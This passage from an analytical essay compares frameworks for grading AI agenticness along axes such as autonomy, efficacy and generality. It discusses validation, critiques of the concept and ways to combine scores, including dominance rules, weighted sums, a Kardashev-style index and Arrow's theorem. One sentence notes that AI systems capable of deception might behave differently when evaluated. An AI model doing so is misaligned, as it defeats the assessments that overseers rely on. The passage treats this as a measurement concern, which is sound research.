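Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that choosing and validating metrics for each dimension "remains a significant undertaking". According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version is still conceptual and has no quantitative indicators that someone could apply. It also leaves open whether the axes have the right number of levels and who should set the boundaries between them.

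The preprint suggests some measurements. One idea for measuring goal complexity comes from hierarchical planning, which breaks a broad goal into subgoals and then into single actions. AlphaZero's search has a goal and moves but no subgoals. A language-model agent's task list supplies subgoals, so its goals would score as more complex. However, an agent could raise its score by writing longer lists.

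Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest using the length of the tasks a system can complete, compared with the effort they take people. This is close to METR's time horizon, so data already exist, but the same number would then determine both goal complexity and long-term planning. For efficacy, they mention adding the speed of an agent's actions, the scale of their impact and whether anyone can reverse them. Scale would be particularly useful, because an agent with ten users currently gets the same level as one with a hundred million.

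Another check is whether the four axes measure different things. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version gives an example that separates goal complexity from generality. A system that manages the world's air traffic would have extremely complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant might do easy jobs in many. The published profiles also separate these two axes, with Waymo's car ranking above ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity and below it on generality.

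The systems in the published table don't separate efficacy from goal complexity, because none of them scores higher than another on one axis and lower on the other. With only four systems, this could easily be a coincidence. A controller that opens and shuts one valve in a chemical plant would be an exception, since it has a very simple goal and could do a great deal of damage. Future studies should include systems like this.

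The most convincing validation would compare agents' levels with what happens later. If the levels work, agents at autonomy level A.4 should run longer between human decisions than agents at A.2 doing similar jobs, and mistakes by agents at efficacy level E.4 should on average cost more to fix than mistakes by agents at E.2. Companies and regulators could check both predictions using activity logs and incident reports.

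### Properties that are hard to observe

Timaite and Castelle criticise Chan and colleagues for characterising agency by a mix of observable and unobservable properties. This description is fair, although some of the properties are much easier to observe than others. Directness of impact is easy to observe because we can check, for example, whether anyone approved an email. Goal-directedness concerns how a system "acts", so behaviour is evidence for it. Long-term planning is harder to observe because it depends on what the makers designed or trained the system to do, which outsiders may not know.

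Dung, who uses a similar list of dimensions, argues that researchers can study all of them through a system's behaviour, its algorithm or its training. In one method from animal research, experimenters teach an animal to work for a food and then make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill. An animal that keeps working for the food is acting from habit, while one that stops is taking account of the food's current value.

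Something similar would work for AI systems. If someone changed AlphaZero's scoring so that stalemate counted as a win, the search would use the new value wherever it reached a stalemate, while the network would still evaluate positions by the old rule. A shopping agent's user could say halfway through the job that they no longer want the cake.

Dung allows one exception, for systems capable of deception, which might behave differently from how they otherwise would. Looking inside the system could help. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and controlling a language-model agent's agency through its internal representations, along three dimensions: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it holds to a goal. This is promising, but the dimensions don't match Chan and colleagues' four properties, so the results couldn't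 go directly into the table above.

### Agency as a status that people grant

Timaite and Castelle also object, more basically, to asking how much agency a system has, because they think agency is a status that people give to one another and sometimes to machines. Their account, taken from linguistic anthropology, divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and foresee how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, as well as the rights and duties that an agent may have to answer for.

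The definitions they examine from 1990s AI research mostly include control and design but leave out accountability. They say Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rely on such definitions uncritically. They also suspect that talk of "increasingly agentic" models is convenient for companies, which could blame the agent when something goes wrong.

By this standard, neither AlphaZero nor a language-model agent has much agency. Timaite and Castelle ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return, and they assume most readers will find the idea absurd.

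Defenders of the scales can accept most of this. Bent chose the word "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical and social meanings of "agency". And a system that can send an email without approval can do so whether or not anyone regards it as an agent.

The objection works better against the idea that a profile describes the system alone. Autonomy and directness of impact depend on how a system and the people around it divide the work. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars. If scores reflect current permissions, a car's profile changes when it loses its licence, even though its software stays the same. As for blame, a score sheet can name the company or person responsible for each system, so that nobody thinks a high autonomy score excuses them.

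### Agents that only look like agents

In *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025), the test for real agency is whether a system produces and maintains itself. Gardner and Baulin call such systems "agential" and think that only living things currently qualify. They call present AI agents merely "agentic", meaning that these agents appear to pursue goals by themselves. They regard words like "belief" and "goal" as loose descriptions of mathematical operations and warn that such words can hide how the systems work.

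Neither AlphaZero nor a language-model agent builds or repairs itself, so both fail the test completely and it can't help us compare them. Bent cites an older distinction between behavioural autonomy (flexible, goal-directed action in changing conditions) and constitutive autonomy (organising and maintaining oneself). The published scales grade the behavioural kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* also explicitly uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

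Dung goes further and rejects self-production as a requirement. An account of agency that ruled out machines in advance would deny agency even to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human, which Dung finds implausible. *Agency in Humans and AI* makes the point with simpler cases. A sponge larva swims towards light and looks for a place to settle, and a smart robot vacuum cleaner maps a room and responds to dust. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path as either of them, but only the larva and the vacuum cleaner use information and internal resources to get something done.

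AlphaZero is a good test of the complaint about loose descriptions because its search follows a published formula. Someone without a computer can still predict its behaviour better from "it is trying to win" than from the formula. Both are correct, and people use them for different purposes.

Gardner and Baulin also complain that many definitions of agents are hard to measure, especially those that rely on autonomy, intention or rationality. This is a stronger criticism, and the lack of validated measurements for the published levels supports it.

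### Intentionality as a missing axis

Philosophers traditionally think of an agent as someone who acts for reasons. Dung has a dimension for this, intentionality, but the three frameworks designed for governance don't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel left it out deliberately. They don't require an agent to have human-like mental states, and they give the example of a robot that crosses a room without having human-like beliefs about it.

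Dung's proposal requires beliefs as well as reflection on reasons. Beliefs are pieces of information that a system can combine and use for different purposes, and that it revises when it gets new evidence.

AlphaZero does badly on both counts. Its network mainly represents who is likely to win a chess position and which moves look good, and AlphaZero can use this information only to win. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whom Dung discusses, would give it a higher score. Butlin argues that systems of a related type act for reasons, because they represent the outcomes of their actions and how valuable those outcomes are. Dung replies that this is the more demanding form of goal-directedness, for which AlphaZero already gets credit. Counting it again as intentionality would reward the same ability twice. AlphaZero also has no way to examine its reasons, so a score of "none" is fair.

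Language-model agents are much harder to score because it is unclear whether their apparent reflection is real. For example, an agent can write down why it chose a shop, admit the reason was bad when the user points out a mistake, and choose another. Timaite and Castelle cite research that casts doubt on whether the explanations models give afterwards have much to do with how they produced their answers. Dung would accept verbal reasoning as evidence, together with methods that track a system's internal representations. Until researchers have combined the two for a particular agent, its score should be "disputed".

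Leaving intentionality out is reasonable for safety rules, because a mistaken payment costs the same whether or not the agent had a reason for it. The omission matters more for questions about moral status, where Dung thinks agency may be relevant. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system deserves moral consideration shouldn't rely on the four governance axes, and would probably find intentionality more important than any of them.

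### Differences of degree and of kind

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 have the same level of autonomy, but AlphaGo runs one algorithm for one purpose, while Claude takes instructions in ordinary language about almost anything. They may be different kinds of system, a difference that a common scale doesn't show. Bent's framework partly supports this view, because a system has to meet minimum requirements before it gets any grades, and AlphaZero might not meet them.

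Agents can differ by degree and still fall into distinct types, just as water cools gradually but still freezes. *Agency in Humans and AI* treats each agent as a point in a many-dimensional space and suggests that clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves describe "phase shifts" when developers add reasoning or memory to a model.

Whether AlphaZero and language-model agents belong to different kinds may depend on which dimensions we choose. *Agency in Humans and AI* lists seven basic capacities, which it regards as working together as a unit:

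- representing the environment and the available actions
- having goals
- estimating the value of each action
- choosing between actions
- planning
- learning from results that differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

AlphaZero has all seven capacities on this list during training and loses only learning when training ends. By this list, it looks similar in kind to a language-model agent. The two differ in the more sophisticated capacities, such as communicating with other agents, self-reflection and regulating one's behaviour by social norms.

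Six profiles are far too few to show whether the systems fall into clusters. Researchers would need to score perhaps a hundred systems and look for gaps between groups. They should include hybrids, such as Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, which combines a language model with strategic reasoning. If many hybrids fell between game agents and language-model agents, it would be hard to argue that the two differ in kind.

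## Combining the scores into one ranking

Ranking AlphaZero and a language-model agent overall requires a rule for combining each agent's scores. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, nearly every reasonable rule ranks the language-model agent first. On Chan and colleagues' properties, the order depends on how the scorer measures long-term planning.

### Dominance

Dung's dominance rule ranks one system above another if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The rule doesn't require weighting the axes. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published levels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools dominates AlphaGo, because the two tie on autonomy and Claude is two levels ahead on each of the other axes.

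Their four systems form six pairs, and dominance settles half of them:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 with tools and AlphaGo | Claude dominates |
| Claude 3.5 with tools and ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude dominates |
| Waymo's car and AlphaGo | Waymo dominates |
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 | No order: AlphaGo leads on autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5 on everything else |
| Waymo's car and ChatGPT-3.5 | No order: ChatGPT-3.5 leads on generality, Waymo on everything else |
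| Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 with tools | No order: Claude leads on generality, Waymo on autonomy and efficacy |

"No order" doesn't mean two systems are equal. If AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 were equal, any improvement to ChatGPT-3.5 would put it ahead. But moving ChatGPT-3.5 from E.2 to E.3 would leave AlphaGo ahead on autonomy, so the rule still wouldn't rank them.

A single disputed score can also remove dominance. AlphaGo can reasonably be scored at A.4 if the scorer counts only the choice of moves, and at that level Claude no longer dominates it. The same dispute determines whether the language-model agent of late 2026 dominates AlphaZero. However, AlphaZero cannot dominate the language-model agent at any level the wording allows, because AlphaZero always scores lower on efficacy and generality.

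### Weighted sums

A weighted sum can rank any pair. The scorer gives each axis a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

score = w_A · A + w_E · E + w_GC · GC + w_G · G

where A, E, GC and G are the levels for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Equal weights produce the same order as simply adding the levels, which gives AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 13 and Waymo's car 14.

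Other weights can put AlphaGo ahead of ChatGPT-3.5. AlphaGo is one level higher on autonomy, one lower on efficacy, one lower on goal complexity and two lower on generality. It therefore leads if

w_A > w_E + w_GC + 2w_G

If the other three axes share the remaining weight equally, autonomy needs more than 4/7 of the total, or about 57%. Someone who thinks generality has nothing to do with agenticness can set its weight to zero, and autonomy then needs more than half.

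AlphaGo needs even more weight on autonomy to outrank Claude. If its autonomy is scored A.3, no choice of weights puts it ahead. At A.4, it leads Claude by one level on autonomy but trails by two on each of the other dimensions, so it ranks higher only if autonomy gets more than two thirds of the total weight.

These thresholds are high, but it is hard to judge how high without knowing which weights are reasonable. As a rough check, if the weights are drawn at random, with every possible split equally likely, AlphaGo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 in one draw out of 12 and, at A.4, above Claude in one out of 27. People don't choose weights at random, though, and someone who cares mostly about independence from human control could have good reasons for an extreme split.

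How AlphaZero ranks against the language-model agent of late 2026 also depends on which disputed levels the scorer accepts. In the table, the other three axes have equal weights.

| Levels for AlphaZero | Levels for the language-model agent | Weight on autonomy that puts AlphaZero ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A.3, GC.2 | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | None: the language-model agent dominates |
| A.4, GC.3 | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | More than 62.5% |
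| A.4, GC.2 | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | More than 67% |
| A.4, GC.2 | A.3, E.4, GC.4, G.4 | More than 73% |

### Why adding levels misleads

The bigger problem with these sums is that the levels are ordinal, so any other increasing numbers would describe the scale equally well.

Suppose we relabel the autonomy levels from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9. The order of the systems on that axis stays the same, but AlphaGo's total becomes 7 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11, while ChatGPT-3.5's is still 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. AlphaGo now ranks above ChatGPT-3.5, although neither system has changed.

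One could defend the new numbers, because the step from A.2 to A.3 might free up more of a person's day than any other on the scale. At A.2 the person has to be ready to take control at any time, while at A.3 they only give input on critical decisions. Waymo's lead over Claude is just as easy to reverse. Relabelling G.3 as 5 (and the levels above it as 6 and 7) gives Claude 15 and Waymo 14.

Relabelling the scores doesn't change a dominance ranking, as long as the order on each axis stays the same. This makes dominance the natural rule for ordinal scales, even though it leaves some pairs of agents unranked.

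Efficacy, one of the four axes, already combines two ratings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign it using a matrix of a system's level of control and its type of environment. If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive control count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments add 0, 1 and 2, the sums match every entry in the matrix except the zeros for systems that can only observe. A system with comprehensive control of a simulation (3 + 0) gets E.3, and so does a robot with constrained control of physical objects (1 + 2). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses. Anyone who adds efficacy to the other axes is therefore using these weights as well as their own.

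### Minimums, products and thresholds

Other simple rules treat uneven profiles differently. A minimum rule scores a system by its lowest level, so strength on one axis can't make up for weakness on another. A product rule multiplies the levels. A threshold rule counts the axes that reach a chosen level, set at 3 in this table.

| System | Sum | Minimum | Product | Axes at level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
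| AlphaGo | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| AlphaZero at A.4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 with tools | 13 | 3 | 108 | 4 |
| Waymo's car | 14 | 2 | 128 | 3 |

Waymo's car ranks first when the scores are combined by sum or product, and Claude ranks first by minimum or threshold. The game agents rank last by every method because they score high only on autonomy.

The rules also depend on different assumptions about the levels. The minimum is meaningful only if level 2 on one axis is comparable to level 2 on another. The product is meaningful only if the ratios between levels are, so that level 4 is twice level 2. Thresholds need the weakest assumptions, because anyone who relabels an axis can relabel its cut-off to match. But they ignore differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off, so a system scoring 5 on every axis would tie with one scoring 3 on every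 axis.

Chan and colleagues don't give a formula for combining their four properties, but they write that a system has more agency the more of these properties it has, "particularly in combination". A sum doesn't fit this phrase very well, because one more level of autonomy adds one point whatever else the system can do. With a product, the same increase raises AlphaGo's score from 6 to 8 and Claude's from 108 to 144. The larger gain for Claude makes sense if autonomy matters more in a system that can do more.

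Using the minimum score also fits badly with Chan and colleagues' view that more of each property tends to increase agency, because improving any property except the weakest leaves the minimum unchanged.

A plain product has the opposite fault of giving no agency at all to a system that lacks one property completely. Adding 1 to each score before multiplying would fix this. For two properties a and b, the result is

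(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Each property then adds to the score on its own, and the last term raises the score further for systems that have both. Using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, AlphaGo scores 48, ChatGPT-3.5 144, Claude 320 and Waymo's car 375. The plain product ranks them in the same order.

However, Chan and colleagues deny that highly autonomous factory robots have agency, which fits the plain product better. Their wording therefore favours multiplying the scores in some way, but doesn't show which way.

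### A composite modelled on the Kardashev scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a full scoring system with a single total. The original Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki's version ranks AI systems from level 0 (fixed automation) to level 4 ("full AGI"), with superintelligence as level 5.

The scale has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical embodiment, accuracy of the system's picture of the world, and economic throughput. An evaluator would run a system on a fixed set of tasks and turn each result into a number from 0 to 1. For example, autonomy depends on how many actions the system takes without interruption, up to a cap. Generality depends on the share of task families in which its average quality passes a threshold. The conversion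 for each axis is

x = (r − L) / (U − L)

where r is the raw result, L is a lower anchor such as a well-tuned language-model agent, and U is an upper anchor such as a team of experts. Results outside the anchors count as 0 or 1.

The total, called the AAI-Index, is a weighted geometric mean:

index = (x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where W is the sum of the weights. By default, self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and everything else 1. Chojecki wanted the index to penalise lopsided systems, and a geometric mean does this because a single very low score pulls down the whole product. He also offers an optional extra penalty, which multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median.

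The only results so far come from 100 simulated runs of imaginary systems, and Chojecki makes no claims about real systems. The table compares his printed values with those his formula gives for the printed axis scores, using his default weights for software.

| Imaginary system | Autonomy | Self-revision | Printed index | Index by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office bot that follows a script | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
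| Language-model agent | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Self-improving agent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Team of agents with a planner and a critic | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Chojecki states that a zero on any axis forces the index to 0, yet he gives positive index values to two systems that have a zero. Rounding can't explain this, because even a self-revision score of 0.004 would give the language-model agent an index of only about 0.2. The published values of 0.40 and 0.47 match plain averages of the nine scores in his table, but the other two don't.

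The error matters because the choice between a plain average and a geometric mean determines how systems with very uneven scores rank. Under the stated formula, a trained AlphaZero would score 0 because it doesn't revise itself. A language-model agent that doesn't improve itself would also score 0, so the index wouldn't help compare the two.

Using numbers between 0 and 1 also doesn't remove the problem of arbitrary distances, because someone has to choose the anchors. Suppose two systems have raw results on two equally weighted axes:

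| System | First axis | Second axis | Product with L = 0 on the first axis | Product with L = 0.2 on the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

P leads when the first axis starts at 0, and Q leads when it starts at 0.2. Chojecki asks evaluators to publish their anchors and keep them fixed for as long as a leaderboard runs. This prevents anyone from changing the anchors to favour a particular agent, but it doesn't show that the original choice was right.

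A system gets the highest level whose requirements it meets, so the index doesn't determine its level. A level 1 agent has to succeed with at least three tools, which AlphaZero couldn't do. A level 2 agent must keep at least 80% of its index for a week while interfaces change and nobody repairs the agent. These threshold rules depend less on the formula than the index does.

### Arrow's theorem

Replacing one formula with another won't solve the general problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to ranking by several criteria. The axes take the place of the voters, and the AI systems take the place of the candidates. We might want a ranking rule to meet all these conditions:

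- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, so if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.
- If one system is higher than another on every axis, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on their own scores, and adding or removing a third system doesn't affect it.
- No single axis always decides the result.
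- It uses only the order of the systems on each axis, without distances or comparisons between axes.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet them all when there are at least two axes and three systems.

A vote among the axes shows how things go wrong. One system beats another if it is higher on more axes. On the published levels this works well and gives the order Waymo, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo. But consider three invented systems:

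| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on autonomy and generality, Y beats Z on autonomy and efficacy, and Z beats X on efficacy and generality. Each system loses to another on two of the three properties, so a majority vote produces no top system.

*Theory choice and social choice* (Okasha, 2011) applied Arrow's theorem to how scientists choose between theories. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that there is no unique procedure for this choice. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) explains his reasons: criteria such as accuracy and simplicity are imprecise and can conflict, so scientists can weigh them differently and still be equally rational. If Arrow's theorem applies, there may be no acceptable procedure at all, which is worse than Kuhn thought.

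Agenticness is multidimensional in the sense defined by Hedden and Nebel (2024), because whether and how far a system is agentic depends on several underlying dimensions. A country's degree of democracy, for example, depends on elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its judges. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* examines how to combine the dimensions of concepts such as democracy and welfare.

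### Ways around the theorem

Every way around the theorem gives up at least one condition. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, match several of these choices to particular rules:

| Condition given up | Resulting rule | Cost for ranking AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking | Dominance | Some pairs stay unranked |
| No cycles | Vote among the axes | There may be no top system |
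| Order only, by adding comparable distances | Weighted sum | Someone has to measure the distances and set the weights |
| Order only, by adding meaningful ratios | Weighted product | Each axis needs a true zero |

Chojecki's index is a weighted product, which would have a good theoretical basis if zero on each axis meant that the property was completely absent. But when a language-model agent is the lower anchor, zero means only that a system is no better than that agent.

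Okasha favours using more information than order alone, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, and connects it to the methods statisticians use to select models. A more complicated model usually fits the data better, but it may predict new data worse. Some selection methods therefore subtract a fixed penalty for each extra parameter, with the size of the penalty derived from the model's expected predictive accuracy. Fit and simplicity can share one scale because both matter for predicting new data.

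Nobody has established such a rate for autonomy and generality. It is hard to see how anyone could while the goal is only to measure "agenticness", because there is no further quantity that both axes help to predict. Critics have objected to Okasha's proposal even for scientific theories, arguing that the extra information isn't available in the way the proposal requires.

Michael Morreau, a critic whom Okasha later answered, disputes the condition that a rule must work for every combination of scores. He argues that Kuhn's criteria can rank a given set of rival theories in only a few ways, so a rule needn't handle the rest. This helps if we want to rank only AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and Waymo's car, since AlphaGo will never be more general than Claude. But a regulator's rule must also handle systems that don't exist yet, which could have almost any combination of scores.

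*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* offers another option, which is to grade every criterion in the same vocabulary. If "high" meant the same amount on every axis, we could compare levels across axes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel number all four of their scales from 0 to 5, but they don't always use the same word for the same level. They call ChatGPT-3.5's E.2 "intermediate", but that word means level 3 on the autonomy and goal complexity scales. They also call G.3 "high", a word that means level 4 on the autonomy scale.

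Scores from different frameworks can also be on different types of scale. METR measures time horizons in hours, so 16 hours is twice eight, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of generality are only ordered. Hedden and Nebel discuss an impossibility theorem for dimensions on different types of scale, and propose a qualitative framework for comparing them. A scorer who combines METR's hours with these levels can't assume that the total is as precise as the hours.

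### Dominance on Chan and colleagues' properties

Neither system matches or beats the other on every one of Chan and colleagues' properties. AlphaZero scores higher on goal-directedness, and the language-model agent scores higher on directness of impact. They tie on underspecification, which Chan and colleagues apply only to how a goal is reached. On long-term planning, AlphaZero scores higher if the scorer measures how far ahead the system looks, and the language-model agent scores higher if the scorer measures how long the task would take a human.

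The meaning of planning therefore decides a vote among the properties:

| Properties counted | Planning as look-ahead | Planning as human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' four | AlphaZero wins 2–1 | Language-model agent wins 2–1 |
| The same four plus underspecified ends | Tie, 2–2 | Language-model agent wins 3–1 |

This is the strongest case for ranking AlphaZero above a language-model agent. It depends on measuring planning by look-ahead and on leaving out the ability to work out what a vague request means. A vote also doesn't reflect how far apart the systems are. A scorer worried about harm would probably give more weight to directness of impact than to the other properties.

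The language-model agent could dominate AlphaZero only if the scorer measured planning by working time and judged the two equal on goal-directedness, where AlphaZero clearly leads.

### Does the *Nature* article reject a single axis?

In a news report on the *Nature* version of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, 凤凰网 says that systems can't be ranked on a single axis from less to more agentic. The outlet presents this as a lesson from the four profiles but doesn't quote the article. In the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't make this claim. They don't weight their axes or combine them into a total score, but they don't argue against doing so either. It is safer to credit the claim to the outlet than to them.

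The claim is right about the report's two examples, AlphaGo versus ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo's car versus Claude, because dominance can't order either pair. But it is too strong as a general statement, since three of the six pairs keep the same order under any choice of weights.

### Ranking for one stated purpose

A ranking is much easier to defend when it is designed to answer a practical question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each axis to a different decision about oversight, so the decision being made can determine which axes to use. The cut-offs in this table are illustrative.

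| Purpose | Rule | Result on the published levels |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the strictness of safety requirements | Efficacy alone | Waymo, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5, AlphaGo |
| Judging how hard it is to check what a system is doing | Goal complexity alone | Waymo and Claude tied, then ChatGPT-3.5, then AlphaGo |
| Deciding which systems need rules across several sectors | Generality of at least 3 | Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 qualify |
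| Deciding which systems need live monitoring | Autonomy and efficacy both at least 3 | Waymo and Claude qualify |

Ranking by efficacy alone makes efficacy a dictator in Arrow's sense. That is a flaw in a measure of overall agenticness, but it is reasonable here because the regulator asked about efficacy.

Whether an agent needs live monitoring depends on both its autonomy and its efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect monitoring to autonomy and suggest that A.4 agents may need it continuously, but a chess program at A.4 doesn't. They do consider efficacy at A.5, where wholly contained efficacy is one of their conditions for accepting full autonomy. Both axes matter in an example from 凤凰网, in which a highly autonomous controller of an electricity grid misreads the voltage and reroutes power wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm.

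For some purposes, the scores can also be put in a common unit. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes insurance that prices risk according to a system's agency, along with limits on agency in particular domains. An insurer could estimate from past claims how much each extra level of autonomy or efficacy adds to the expected cost of accidents. These estimates would supply the weights and express the distances between levels in money. The ranking would measure insurance risk, so an agent that did a lot of harmless work by itself could rank low. A domain limit doesn't need a ranking, because it only has to set a maximum level, for instance for agents in hospitals.

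Companies usually want to know how much work they can hand over. Chojecki concedes that a composite index doesn't show this, and suggests plotting the quality of a system's work against the amount of human help it gets. Suppose agent P produces work of quality 0.9 with frequent help and 0.5 alone, while agent Q produces 0.8 with frequent help and 0.7 alone. A company with staff available to help should choose P, and one that wants to leave the agent running overnight should choose Q. If one agent's curve is always higher, that agent is the better choice for those tasks however much help the company can give.

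Someone who publishes a ranking for a stated purpose should choose the rule before looking at the results, then repeat the calculation with the alternative values of every disputed score. Under the monitoring rule, the disputed scores don't change the result for AlphaZero or the language-model agent of late 2026. AlphaZero doesn't qualify whether it is scored A.3 or A.4, because its efficacy is E.1, and the language-model agent qualifies whether it is scored E.3 or E.4.
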